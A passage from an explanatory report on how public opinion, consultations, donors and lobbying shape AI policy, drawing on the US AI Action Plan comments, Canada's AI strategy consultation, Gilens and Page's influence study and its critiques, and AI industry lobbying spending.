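People who support open models may still be concerned about AI. Many commenters mentioned risks, and someone could favor openness because they fear that a few companies will control the technology. But the large share of individuals in this consultation is very weak evidence of whether it conveyed the fears that polls find.

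### The AI Action Plan

The request for comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses, about thirty times as many as NTIA's inquiry. It ran from February 6 to March 15, 2025, and the total comes from NITRD, a federal office that coordinates technology research, which published the comments. According to Tech Brew (2025), those who wrote or signed comments included Paul McCartney, New York governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman.

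The administration had already chosen a direction, and its request sought ideas for keeping burdensome requirements from hampering private companies' work on AI. When the White House (2025) announced the comments, it said it had sought the views of academia, industry groups, companies and governments. It didn't mention individuals, who sent more than nine in ten of the comments.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to sort the comments by sender and outlook. It counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that includes trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. The IAPP, an association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, divided the comments more usefully, into 755 from organizations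 of all kinds and more than 9,000 from individuals.

Carvão and colleagues discarded another 485 comments that their model classified as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One asked for data centers in Utah, and another said AI "has no place in the future of America". Discarding such comments makes sense in a study of detailed policy proposals. But a person who doesn't want AI has expressed a clear view, and a government that filtered its comments the same way would miss some of the strongest opposition. Carvão and colleagues did keep 463 comments that were deeply skeptical of AI but had little policy detail. Some of these called for a halt to AI development.

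The White House released the plan in July 2025. The table shows the IAPP's comparison of the plan with the comments. It also includes some of the requests that Carvão and colleagues describe.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More energy and data centers | Many organizations, including Amazon and Microsoft | Promised support and faster permits |
| AI education and training | Many organizations, including Amazon and Google | Supported both |
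| A national standard that overrides state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Google and several investors | Told agencies to consider states' AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Protection for copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals and many organizations | Left it out |
| A national privacy law | Many organizations | Left it out |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organizations | Set none, though it supported more testing |

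Industry did much better than individuals by this comparison. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan, and also found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. Individuals were strongly concerned about AI's impact on life, while other groups wrote more about developing the technology.

The overlap between the comments and the plan doesn't show that the comments shaped the plan. The administration and the technology companies already agreed on a great deal before the consultation opened, and companies had good reason to request things they expected to get. The plan also included ideas that few organizations had asked for, such as a campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI and Meta would probably have got much of what they wanted even if nobody had commented. The result is more discouraging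 for individuals. More than 9,000 of them commented, and the plan left out the subject that the IAPP says nearly all of them raised.

That subject was copyright, not loss of control. The IAPP focused its analysis on organizations, so "nearly all" may be an impression rather than a careful count. Still, a huge response about AI can clearly contain little about the gravest risks. Anthropic, an exception among the companies, asked the government to evaluate powerful models for national security risks and keep the federal AI Safety Institute. The plan did encourage research into how AI systems work so that people can control them better, which at least touches on the fear of losing control, but it was advisory and could not require companies to do anything.

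### Canada's consultation

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, consulted the public on a new AI strategy in October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, an average of about six each. The response was much larger than Australia's, though Canada has less than twice Australia's population. It was also skewed toward people who work with the technology. ISED's web page about the results, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, puts the share from technology and cybersecurity at 35%, compared with 15% from arts and recreation.

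ISED used four language models to identify common themes in the responses. The resulting summary mentions fears about environmental harm, privacy and lost jobs. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit pointed out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the summary doesn't give the number of people who raised each one. BetaKit then searched the responses for keywords and reported in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* that concerns about harm were about as common as interest in economic benefits. This count is informative but rough, since a person who writes "jobs" may expect AI to create them or destroy them.

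In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the legal scholar Michael Geist argues that the summary hides disagreement and criticizes what the government left out. Scassa explains in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that Geist ran reports from the government's AI task force through two other language models and got noticeably different results. Geist suspects that ISED softened the findings. But different models and instructions could produce different summaries even if no one softened anything, and Geist tested the task force's reports, not the public's answers. Scassa thinks other governments have probably used AI on consultations without disclosing it, so Canada deserves some credit for naming its models.

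An AI summary of public comments might favor some views over others. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models to comment on proposed American rules and compared the results with comments from real people. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's points were about procedure, compared with 16% of the points people made. Most of the models agreed least with labor unions. The researchers fear that an AI summary would have the same slant, though they tested how models write comments, not how they summarize them.

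The task force gave 28 people, appointed by the minister responsible for AI, another way to advise the government. They produced nearly 350 pages of recommendations. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* quotes one recommendation: "We must aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment". On that view, public worry is an obstacle to the strategy rather than a reason to change it.

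Critics who thought the government's process neglected a broader range of views set up the People's Consultation on AI, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that it sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers in March 2026. Several raised concerns about job losses. Some came from group discussions, so more than 65 people took part, but volunteers couldn't match the reach of a government consultation.

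### One mention of "takeover" at the United Nations

Organizations that respond to consultations may also say little about the most extreme risks. Of 1,534 written submissions to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, only one mentions "takeover", while 15 mention "superintelligence", 32 discuss biological risks and 518 mention "cyber". These counts come from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank.

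The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. "Takeover" is common among AI safety specialists, but a worried teacher or diplomat would be more likely to write about "loss of control" or "human oversight", and many people would write in a language other than English. The essay also states that fewer than 1% of submissions explicitly mention existential risks, but counts of "takeover" and "superintelligence" alone can't establish that. A fair test would require searching for several phrases in every language used and then reading the matches. The author did the count and argues for more spending on advocacy, which a low number supports.

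The broader conclusion, that few submissions focused on extreme risks, is probably still right. If many had dealt with AI that people can't control, more than 15 would surely have used the word "superintelligence". But it would be inaccurate to say that only one organization was worried about extreme risks.

The essay also shows why an organization's silence about a risk can mislead officials. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, because the groups feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. The groups' caution may have helped them get a hearing, but officials could not have learned from the joint text which risks worried them most.

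### Business influence and usable evidence

Researchers found signs of business influence on American rules long before governments held consultations on AI. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analyzed about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but showed no similar tendency toward other commenters. This is a correlation, so businesses may have got the changes they wanted through their comments, through private meetings or because the agencies already agreed with them.

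Another possibility is that businesses sent better comments. Under the law, comments are meant to provide data and arguments, not votes. A company's records showing that a safety test would cost ten times the agency's estimate are more useful to the agency than the ten-thousandth copy of a form letter. An agency that gives more weight to detailed comments may therefore favor business without being biased toward it. To distinguish bias from a preference for detail, researchers would have to compare how agencies treat equally detailed comments from businesses and from other commenters.

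The ability to produce detailed evidence depends partly on money. Spangher and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory of "information capture", which holds that wealthy participants dominate rulemaking by supplying the technical and legal arguments that agencies have to address. In their own data, 63% of industry comments were mainly about economic costs and benefits, compared with 7% of individuals' comments. Legal issues were the main subject of 67% of law firms' comments and 5% of individuals' comments. Individuals wrote more about the environment, health and fairness.

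Spangher and colleagues say this confirms Wagner's theory, but it shows only what each group wrote about. Companies would presumably write about costs even if agencies ignored those comments. The data also don't support dismissing individuals as uninformed, since nearly one in ten of their comments was technical. Another legal scholar, Nina Mendelson, argues that agencies should also take seriously comments that are less technical, as expressions of what the public wants.

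Mendelson's argument matters for advanced AI because some of the most important questions are about values. AI companies have much of the evidence on whether a test can detect a dangerous model, but they have no special authority on how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept. An agency may have to explain why it still relies on a test if someone commenting on a proposed AI rule points out that the test failed to detect a dangerous model. But if she writes that even a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing control of AI is too high, the agency can just note her concern, even though millions of people may share her view.

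## Whose preferences become policy

People who get no answer from an office may still get the policy they want, because legislators also read polls, fear elections and sometimes agree with the public. Political scientists have therefore compared public opinion with what governments did across hundreds of issues. The best-known comparison found that average Americans have almost no independent influence over federal policy. If that is right, public worry about AI might change little even if every letter reached a decision-maker.

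### How Gilens and Page measured influence

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002. Each asked a national sample whether they favored or opposed a specific change in federal policy. Researchers searched news reports and government records to see whether the change happened within four years. The study covers far more issues than the experiments on legislators' votes, but its results are correlations because researchers can't randomly assign public opinion.

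For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income, to represent the average citizen, and at the 90th percentile, to represent the affluent. Households at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which made them comfortable but far less wealthy than a major political donor.

They also measured where organized interests stood. Their 43 groups came from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, plus ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Researchers coded each group as strongly or somewhat for or against each change, then calculated a score:

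alignment = ln(strongly for + ½ × somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ × somewhat against + 1)

The logarithm, ln, makes each extra group on a side count for less than the one before. A second strong supporter adds 0.41 to the score, while an eleventh adds only 0.09. If one group strongly favored an AI safety bill, four strongly opposed it and two somewhat opposed it, the score would be ln 2 − ln 6, or about −1.1.

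The last step was a regression, which estimates how much each factor is related to the outcome when the others stay the same:

chance of adoption = a + b₁ × average citizens + b₂ × affluent citizens + b₃ × interest groups

The table shows the estimated coefficients (the b terms).

| Whose position | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested with the other two | Standard error of the second figure |
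| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

With the other two factors at neutral, these coefficients imply an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favored a change and a 45% chance when four in five did. The chance was 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it, and 47% when groups were strongly in favor. It stayed around 30% whatever average citizens thought.

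"Near zero" influence means that if affluent people and interest groups like two proposals equally, then in the model both have almost the same chance of becoming policy, even if 20% of average citizens support one and 80% support the other. Average citizens could still get what they want quite often, because affluent people usually want the same thing. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence" and argue that it is a poor substitute for influence.

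Interest groups did little to make up for this. Their overall position was almost unrelated to what average citizens wanted (a correlation of 0.04), and business groups leaned slightly the other way (−0.10). Business groups also had a larger combined effect (a coefficient of 0.43) than unions and other membership groups (0.24), mainly because about twice as many business groups were active on each issue. A single business group was about as influential as a single membership group.

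### When the rich and the middle agree

The main difficulty with the study is that average and affluent Americans have such similar opinions. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 policies and counted how often majorities of the two groups disagreed. The table combines their counts with the decisions two hypothetical governments would make, one that always follows average Americans and one that always follows affluent Americans.

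| Majority opinion | Policies | A government that obeys the middle | A government that obeys the rich | Policies actually adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both in favor | 978 | Adopts | Adopts | 385 (39%) |
| Both opposed | 616 | Rejects | Rejects | 143 (23%) |
| Only the middle in favor | 78 | Adopts | Rejects | 20 (26%) |
| Only the rich in favor | 107 | Rejects | Adopts | 40 (37%) |

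A government that followed the rich and one that followed the middle class would make the same decision on 1,594 policies, or 90% of the total, so those policies can't show which group was in charge. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle class 87 times (47%), a split that chance could easily produce.

This contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that a majority of citizens who disagree with economic elites "generally lose". But it doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence. Of the middle's 87 wins, 67 were cases in which a change that only the rich wanted didn't happen, and most proposed changes fail anyway.

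A fairer comparison is how often each group got a change that the other opposed. The rich did so 37% of the time and the middle class 26%. Branham and colleagues call this gap statistically significant, but the formula used earlier for reply rates gives it a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 25 percentage points. The rich therefore may or may not have a real advantage in getting new policies.

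Poorer people were less likely to get the policies they wanted. Changes with majority support only among the poor passed 19% of the time, compared with 24% for changes without majority support in any income group. The first figure is based on only 70 policies, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that support from the poor alone helped.

Middle-income and affluent Americans also often failed to get the policy changes they wanted. Gilens and Page found that changes favored by at least 80% of the public were adopted only about 43% of the time. Bashir (2015) reanalyzed the data and found that, at that level of support, the rate was 47% for median earners and 52% for the affluent, so even if the affluent dominate American policy, they seem to get limited benefit from it.

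### Is the near-zero estimate reliable?

Bashir also questioned the regression itself. When two groups' opinions move together, a regression has little information for separating their influence. To test the size of this problem, he simulated a world in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4 instead of 0.03. The regression still estimated their influence at essentially zero in more than 20% of his trials.

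Gilens replied that correlated opinions make estimates less precise but don't bias them, and that the reported standard errors already account for this imprecision. He also reran the simulation and found that it had kept only the datasets in which each group's simple relationship with policy resembled the real one, about 5% of those it generated. This selected mostly datasets in which average citizens appeared by chance to have little influence. Without that filter, and without a step that shrank the coefficients by turning the outcome into a yes or no, fewer than 1% of trials gave a near-zero estimate.

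That reply addresses the simulation but not how Gilens and Page prepared their data. In the raw data, the correlation between median and affluent opinion is 0.94. They judged that part of this came from survey errors that affected both groups alike, and their correction reduced the correlation to 0.78. Without the correction, the regression gives results that they consider implausible, so the finding depends on an estimate of how much of the agreement between the two groups is real.

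Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argues that average citizens may be represented about as well as the affluent even where their opinions differ. Suppose that 72% of middle-income people and 60% of affluent people want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both questions, but both support school funding more, so a politician who listened only to the affluent would still start with the policy that middle-income people prefer.

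The real data look much like this example. The two groups' support differed by more than ten points on only 18% of questions, and even on those the correlation between the groups was 0.68. Enns calculated each of those policies' chances of passing if officials had responded to middle-income people exactly as they seemed to respond to the affluent. About two-thirds of the results fell within the margin of error of the original predictions.

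Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that such overlap is not enough. He found that affluent people were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favored. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1% of the policies. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those, about 20 outcomes would have differed between 1981 and 2004.

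Twenty outcomes could include some very important laws, so the count doesn't settle how much the difference matters. The disagreement is also about values, because Enns is mostly concerned with whether people get the policies they want, and Gilens with whether they have any power to get them. People who get the policies they want only while richer people agree with them have no protection if the richer people change their minds.

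### A major reassessment in 2026

The strongest challenge, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, May 2026), examines a method that Gilens used in earlier work and many others copied. To separate the influence of rich and poor, these researchers analyzed only policies on which the two groups' support differed by more than ten points. This restriction can make a group with real influence look powerless.

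In the table's invented example, every extra 20 points of support from the poor raises a policy's chance of adoption by 10 points. Among policies with equal support from the poor, those that the rich like more than the poor do are more likely to pass.

| Type of policy | 30% of the poor in favor | 50% of the poor in favor | 70% of the poor in favor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rich like it more than the poor do | 40% adopted | 50% adopted | No such policies |
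| The rich like it less than the poor do | No such policies | 30% adopted | 40% adopted |
| All policies together | 40% adopted | 40% adopted | 40% adopted |

If each filled cell has the same number of policies, the bottom row is flat, and the poor seem to have no influence. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

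The real data had the same problem. Across 723 policies on which rich and poor differed, the original method gave a coefficient of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns accounted for which group supported each policy more, the coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31. He also simulated a world in which both groups had equal influence, and the original method showed almost no influence for the poor and a lot for the affluent.

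These results don't show that rich and poor have equal influence. In another simulation, where officials ignored the poor completely, the corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31 because their opinions were so close to those of the affluent. Enns accepts that these data can't show which income group officials respond to. He also found that the later regression, which includes interest groups, is sensitive to the correction for survey errors.

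Instead, he treated the public as a single group and compared it with organized interests. Both predicted policy. The coefficients, which are on a different scale from the earlier ones, were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups was small enough to be due to chance.

This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes public opinion on AI will matter, but it doesn't rule out democracy by coincidence. The opinions of the whole public correlate so closely with those of the affluent (0.95) that officials who listened only to the affluent would produce nearly the same result. The New Mexico experiment with district polls is better evidence that average opinion can have an effect of its own, though it covered only one bill.

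The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that the reassessment changes the political picture much. In an exchange with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated..."* (2026), he points out that policies are still more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns replies that this isn't always an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health program for older Americans, so a better chance of passing it would have displeased most affluent people too.

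They agree that the data don't measure the views of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile of income could be two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, and some political donor networks ask for more each year than such a family earns. Gilens and Page defend their measure with a 2011 survey in which the opinions of the top 2% of earners correlated much more strongly with those of the top 10% (0.91) than with those of the average respondent (0.69). This suggests that the very rich also lean toward the views of the top 10%, but most of the top 2% are not billionaires.

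### Evidence from Europe

Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer compared German survey answers with later political decisions and found that, as in the United States, policy tended to follow the rich when rich and poor disagreed. American campaigns depend heavily on private money, which could explain the advantage there, but German parties receive substantial public funding. If the German finding is correct, campaign donations can't be the whole explanation. Politicians' own backgrounds could contribute, since few members of parliament have done working-class jobs.

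Studies of Norway and the Netherlands have also reported large differences between income groups. Enns lists both among the studies that analyzed only policies on which groups disagreed, so Simpson's paradox could have distorted their results. The German findings may have the same problem to the extent that they rest on the same kind of comparison. The European results may still be right, but they no longer independently confirm the American ones.

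Other research on rich democracies reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that taxes and spending largely serve the economic interests of the middle class and that the rich have little influence on redistribution except when parties that represent them are in government. The findings conflict partly because some studies measure economic interests and others measure the preferences people state in polls. A tax system can serve middle-income people well even if it isn't the one they tell pollsters they want.

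### Do rich and poor Americans disagree about AI?

This dispute matters for AI only if income groups want different things. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so large groups of Americans can't disagree much about the basic principle of regulation. Even if the other 14% all belonged to one large group, most of that group would still support the standards.

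If a group makes up a share s of the public, its support must be at least 1 − 0.14/s. The table applies this minimum to groups by income, education, party and gender, using approximate population shares.

| Group | Approximate share of adults | Lowest possible support for safety standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, or men | 50% | 72% |
| People without a college degree | 64% | 78% |
| College graduates | 36% | 61% |
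| Democrats, or Republicans, including people who lean toward the party | 45% | 69% |
| The poorest third, or the richest third | 33% | 58% |
| The richest tenth | 10% | 0% |

Actual support is almost certainly higher than these minimums in most of the groups, because opponents are unlikely to be concentrated in just one. Sampling error could make the minimums slightly lower. If true support were 83%, for example, the minimum for each third of the income distribution would be 49%. But the calculation can't rule out opposition among the richest tenth, who are closest to the affluent citizens in Gilens and Page's study, let alone among investors in AI companies.

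Americans differ more over how serious the danger is. Women and people on lower incomes were the most worried in the Seismic survey. A government that listened mainly to well-off men might therefore support safety standards but treat them as less urgent than most people would like. It might also give less attention to harms such as job losses, which affluent people have more savings to cope with.

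Letters that come mainly from better-off people could likewise convey the public's support for safety standards while understating its worry.

The clearest differences are between the parties. Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast, but Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. In a survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Democratic state legislators also supported formal regulation much more than Republican legislators did.

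Party differences have mattered more than income differences in the past. Enns found a correlation of only 0.43 between strong Democrats' and strong Republicans' opinions on policies from 1999 to 2002, compared with 0.94 between middle-income and affluent people's. Policy in those years followed strong Republicans' preferences and bore almost no relation to strong Democrats'. Republicans held most of the power in Washington for much of that time, so their advantage may not be permanent. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and neglected partisan bias.

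If AI becomes a partisan issue, the policies voters get may depend mostly on which party is in power. For now, majorities in both parties and at most income levels support safety standards, so bias toward the affluent would explain little if Congress failed to require them. Opposition from organized interests is a more plausible explanation, especially since business groups' positions in Gilens and Page's data had little to do with what the public wanted.

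Opponents of a safety law also have an advantage unrelated to money, because they win if Congress does nothing. Most Americans want AI policy to change, but past proposals for change that were almost as popular as AI safety standards failed more often than they succeeded. In Gilens and Page's data, when at least one interest group took a side, most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and favored it in 36%.

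## What organized interests can do that letter writers cannot

Gilens and Page found that government decisions tend to match the positions of interest groups, but their data don't show why. One possible reason is access: a company's lobbyist may talk to a chief of staff for half an hour, while a junior employee logs the letter writer's email. Many people also suspect that campaign donations buy such meetings. Comparing donors with non-donors can't settle this, because donors often give to politicians who agree with them and might have met them anyway.

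### Donors and constituents ask for the same meeting

Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a field experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action wanted more support in Congress for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 House offices to ask for a 30-minute meeting with about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby. The representatives all belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

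Everyone who hoped to attend had given money to political campaigns, but only 64 randomly chosen offices were told this. The emails to those offices described the group as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 said "local constituents". Neither version said who had received the donations.

| Who agreed to attend | Group described as constituents | Group described as donors | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
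| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Any of these, or a legislative assistant or district director | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The word "donors" had a large effect on who came to the meeting but little or no effect on whether one took place. The percentages are based on few offices, however. The representative or chief of staff agreed to meet 8 of the 64 donor groups and 3 of the 127 constituent groups. For senior officials of any kind, the gap is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 24 points by the formula used earlier for reply rates. Donors very probably got better access, but the size of their advantage is uncertain. If the same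 rates held in all 435 House offices, a campaign with donors would reach the representative or chief of staff in about 54 of them, and one without donors in about 10.

Kalla and Broockman list several possible reasons. An office might hope for a donation, or want to stop the donors from giving to an opponent. Staff might think donors know or care more about the issue, or take the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO was serious about its campaign. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons apply. Whatever the reason, the result is the same for a group of worried people who can't afford to donate.

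The experiment also can't show whether better access led to better results. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

After at most two emails, 43% of offices agreed to meet the constituents, a better result than the comparison with donors suggests. Unlike a lone letter writer, the constituents had help from a CREDO employee, who recruited them, wrote to the office and supplied talking points. A local group worried about AI could therefore expect a fair number of meetings with staff even without donors, if somebody does the organizing.

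Donors may have no advantage when officials have less choice about how to respond. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to municipalities in five American states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. Governments are legally required to handle such requests, but they can decline a meeting with a chief of staff. The studies also covered different levels of government, so they don't necessarily conflict.

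### What lobbyists' information achieves

Camp and colleagues worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 to test whether the lobbyists' information changed legislators' public positions. The lobbyists gave the information to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers counted how many then cosponsored the relevant bills or tweeted in support of the relevant budget items.

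| Lobbyist | Legislators in the study | How they got the information | Sign of support | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A citizen advocate for veterans | 81 | Meetings in their offices | Cosponsoring a bill | None found |
| A private college's in-house lobbyist | 210 | Emails | Tweeting | None found |
| The same college lobbyist, a year later | 206 | Emails and post | Tweeting | None found |
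| The president of a colleges' trade association | 196 | Emails | Tweeting | Nobody in either group tweeted |

In the first three experiments, support was 1 to 3 percentage points lower among the legislators the lobbyist contacted, a difference that chance could explain. Contacting legislators two years in a row didn't raise support either.

In the first experiment, an extra group heard the same information about veterans' bills from a member of the legislature's own staff. This raised support by about four points. The raw difference was more than ten points, but by chance the staffer had more of the popular bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are open to information but cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. With only one staffer and one advocate, the staffer may simply have been better at explaining the bills, so the result is promising but needs repeating.

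These experiments probably understate what lobbyists can do. They left out party leaders and, in the last case, important committee leaders. The college lobbyist would not leave contact with the leaders to chance, which suggests the experiment tested lobbying on the legislators who mattered least to him. The lobbyists also made contact after the bills were largely complete, when a company's best opportunity to change the wording would have passed. And a tweet is a poor measure of support, since a legislator can help a college in a budget negotiation without announcing it.

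Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, by Alan Yan, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. That evidence fits the experiment on anti-bullying calls in Michigan. In the other, Christian Grose and colleagues found that legislators' public support rose by 12 points when lobbyists took a member of their staff out to dinner. Talking to staff in the capitol building had no such effect, so the setting mattered more than the lobbyists' expertise. Few constituents will take a legislative aide to dinner, though they can make a phone call as easily as an interest group can.

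### Exchange, persuasion and help for allies

Corporations, unions and other groups spend more than $3 billion a year on lobbying Congress, even though information from lobbyists appears to change few positions. Political scientists have three main theories of what these groups get for their money, and all three can apply to a single meeting.

First, organized interests can offer legislators something in exchange for access. Legislators have little time and need both electoral support and useful information, so they favor people who can offer one or the other, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*. The CREDO experiment fits this theory, but it fits equally well with the idea that donors seem more knowledgeable or committed. Exchange doesn't require a bribe or even a promise. A chief of staff who has met a donor three times may find it natural to return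 the donor's call first.

The second theory is persuasion, in which lobbyists change an official's mind by supplying facts. AI companies have presented much of their lobbying this way, as ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described in 2024. But a lobbyist has a reason to make the same argument whether or not it is true. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a safety test is unworkable, and a company's lobbyist says that it is. By Bayes' rule, if the lobbyist would have said so in any case, the legislator should stay at 50%. If the lobbyist would say so 90% of the time when the test was unworkable and 30% of the time when it was workable, the legislator should move to 75%.

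Lobbyists who expect their false claims to be caught will make fewer of them, which makes their true claims more believable. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private chat in which nine lawmakers from seven states check what AI lobbyists tell them by comparing notes. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who founded it, says that lobbyists were "sometimes saying different things to different people". Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative in the group, says that often only one or two people in a statehouse lead on AI, and they face some of the world's biggest companies. The group has no Republican members, so it doesn't check what lobbyists tell Republicans.

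In the third theory, by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, lobbying is a subsidy for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Suppose a senator's office can spare ten hours a week for AI policy, and an advocacy group does another ten hours of research and drafting for it. The senator's opinion stays the same, but the office can do twice as much. An experiment that measured only changes in legislators' positions would find no effect. ControlAI gave Alex Sobel this kind of help by drafting his superintelligence bill. Constituents can tell Sobel that they support the bill, but few of them could have drafted it.

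Organized interests can also follow a bill line by line. Bores told Axios that while working on New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, he and his co-sponsor removed a section on outside audits that they thought was too weak. Other members of the chat had worried that it would become the most any state could ask for, and Bores says the discussion made them think about how lobbyists could use the provision against them elsewhere. Someone who writes to ask for "AI regulation" is unlikely to know about this section, so a law can lose the part that would have changed what developers do and still satisfy nearly everyone who wrote in.

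### AI lobbying in Washington

AI developers have expanded their lobbying quickly. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, reported that OpenAI had three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

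Older technology companies still spend more. Meta reported spending $5.9 million on lobbying in the same three months (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The table gives figures for the previous quarter, taken from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

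| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in this table total $4.4 million, but POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same quarter. The analysts evidently count differently, so the gap between the $4.4 million and the $7.5 million is not evidence that spending rose by 70%.

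These sums cover every subject the companies lobby on, including taxes, trade and antitrust. A narrower measure, lobbying firms' revenue from AI work, came to almost $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). If each lobbyist spoke to two congressional offices a week, every office would hear from one of the six companies about once a week. By the earlier estimate for one House district, an office also received about one personal letter about AI a week, which an intern would read.

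In *Generative Influence*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) give the broadest count of AI lobbyists. They searched lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles. In 2025, 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on at least one of these, up from 11% in 2022. Because many lobbyists work for several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each lobbyist-client pair. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 pairs (82%), and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients for the remaining 1,094.

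That is almost five to one, but it doesn't measure opposition to AI safety. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on hospital payments counts as much as one who works on nothing else. The clients include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, most of which probably care more about using AI than about rules for the companies that develop it. Public Citizen, which wants much stricter regulation, also says the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal action. The disclosures can't establish that, because Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and the number of AI lobbyists would also grow if companies were just reacting to more AI bills.

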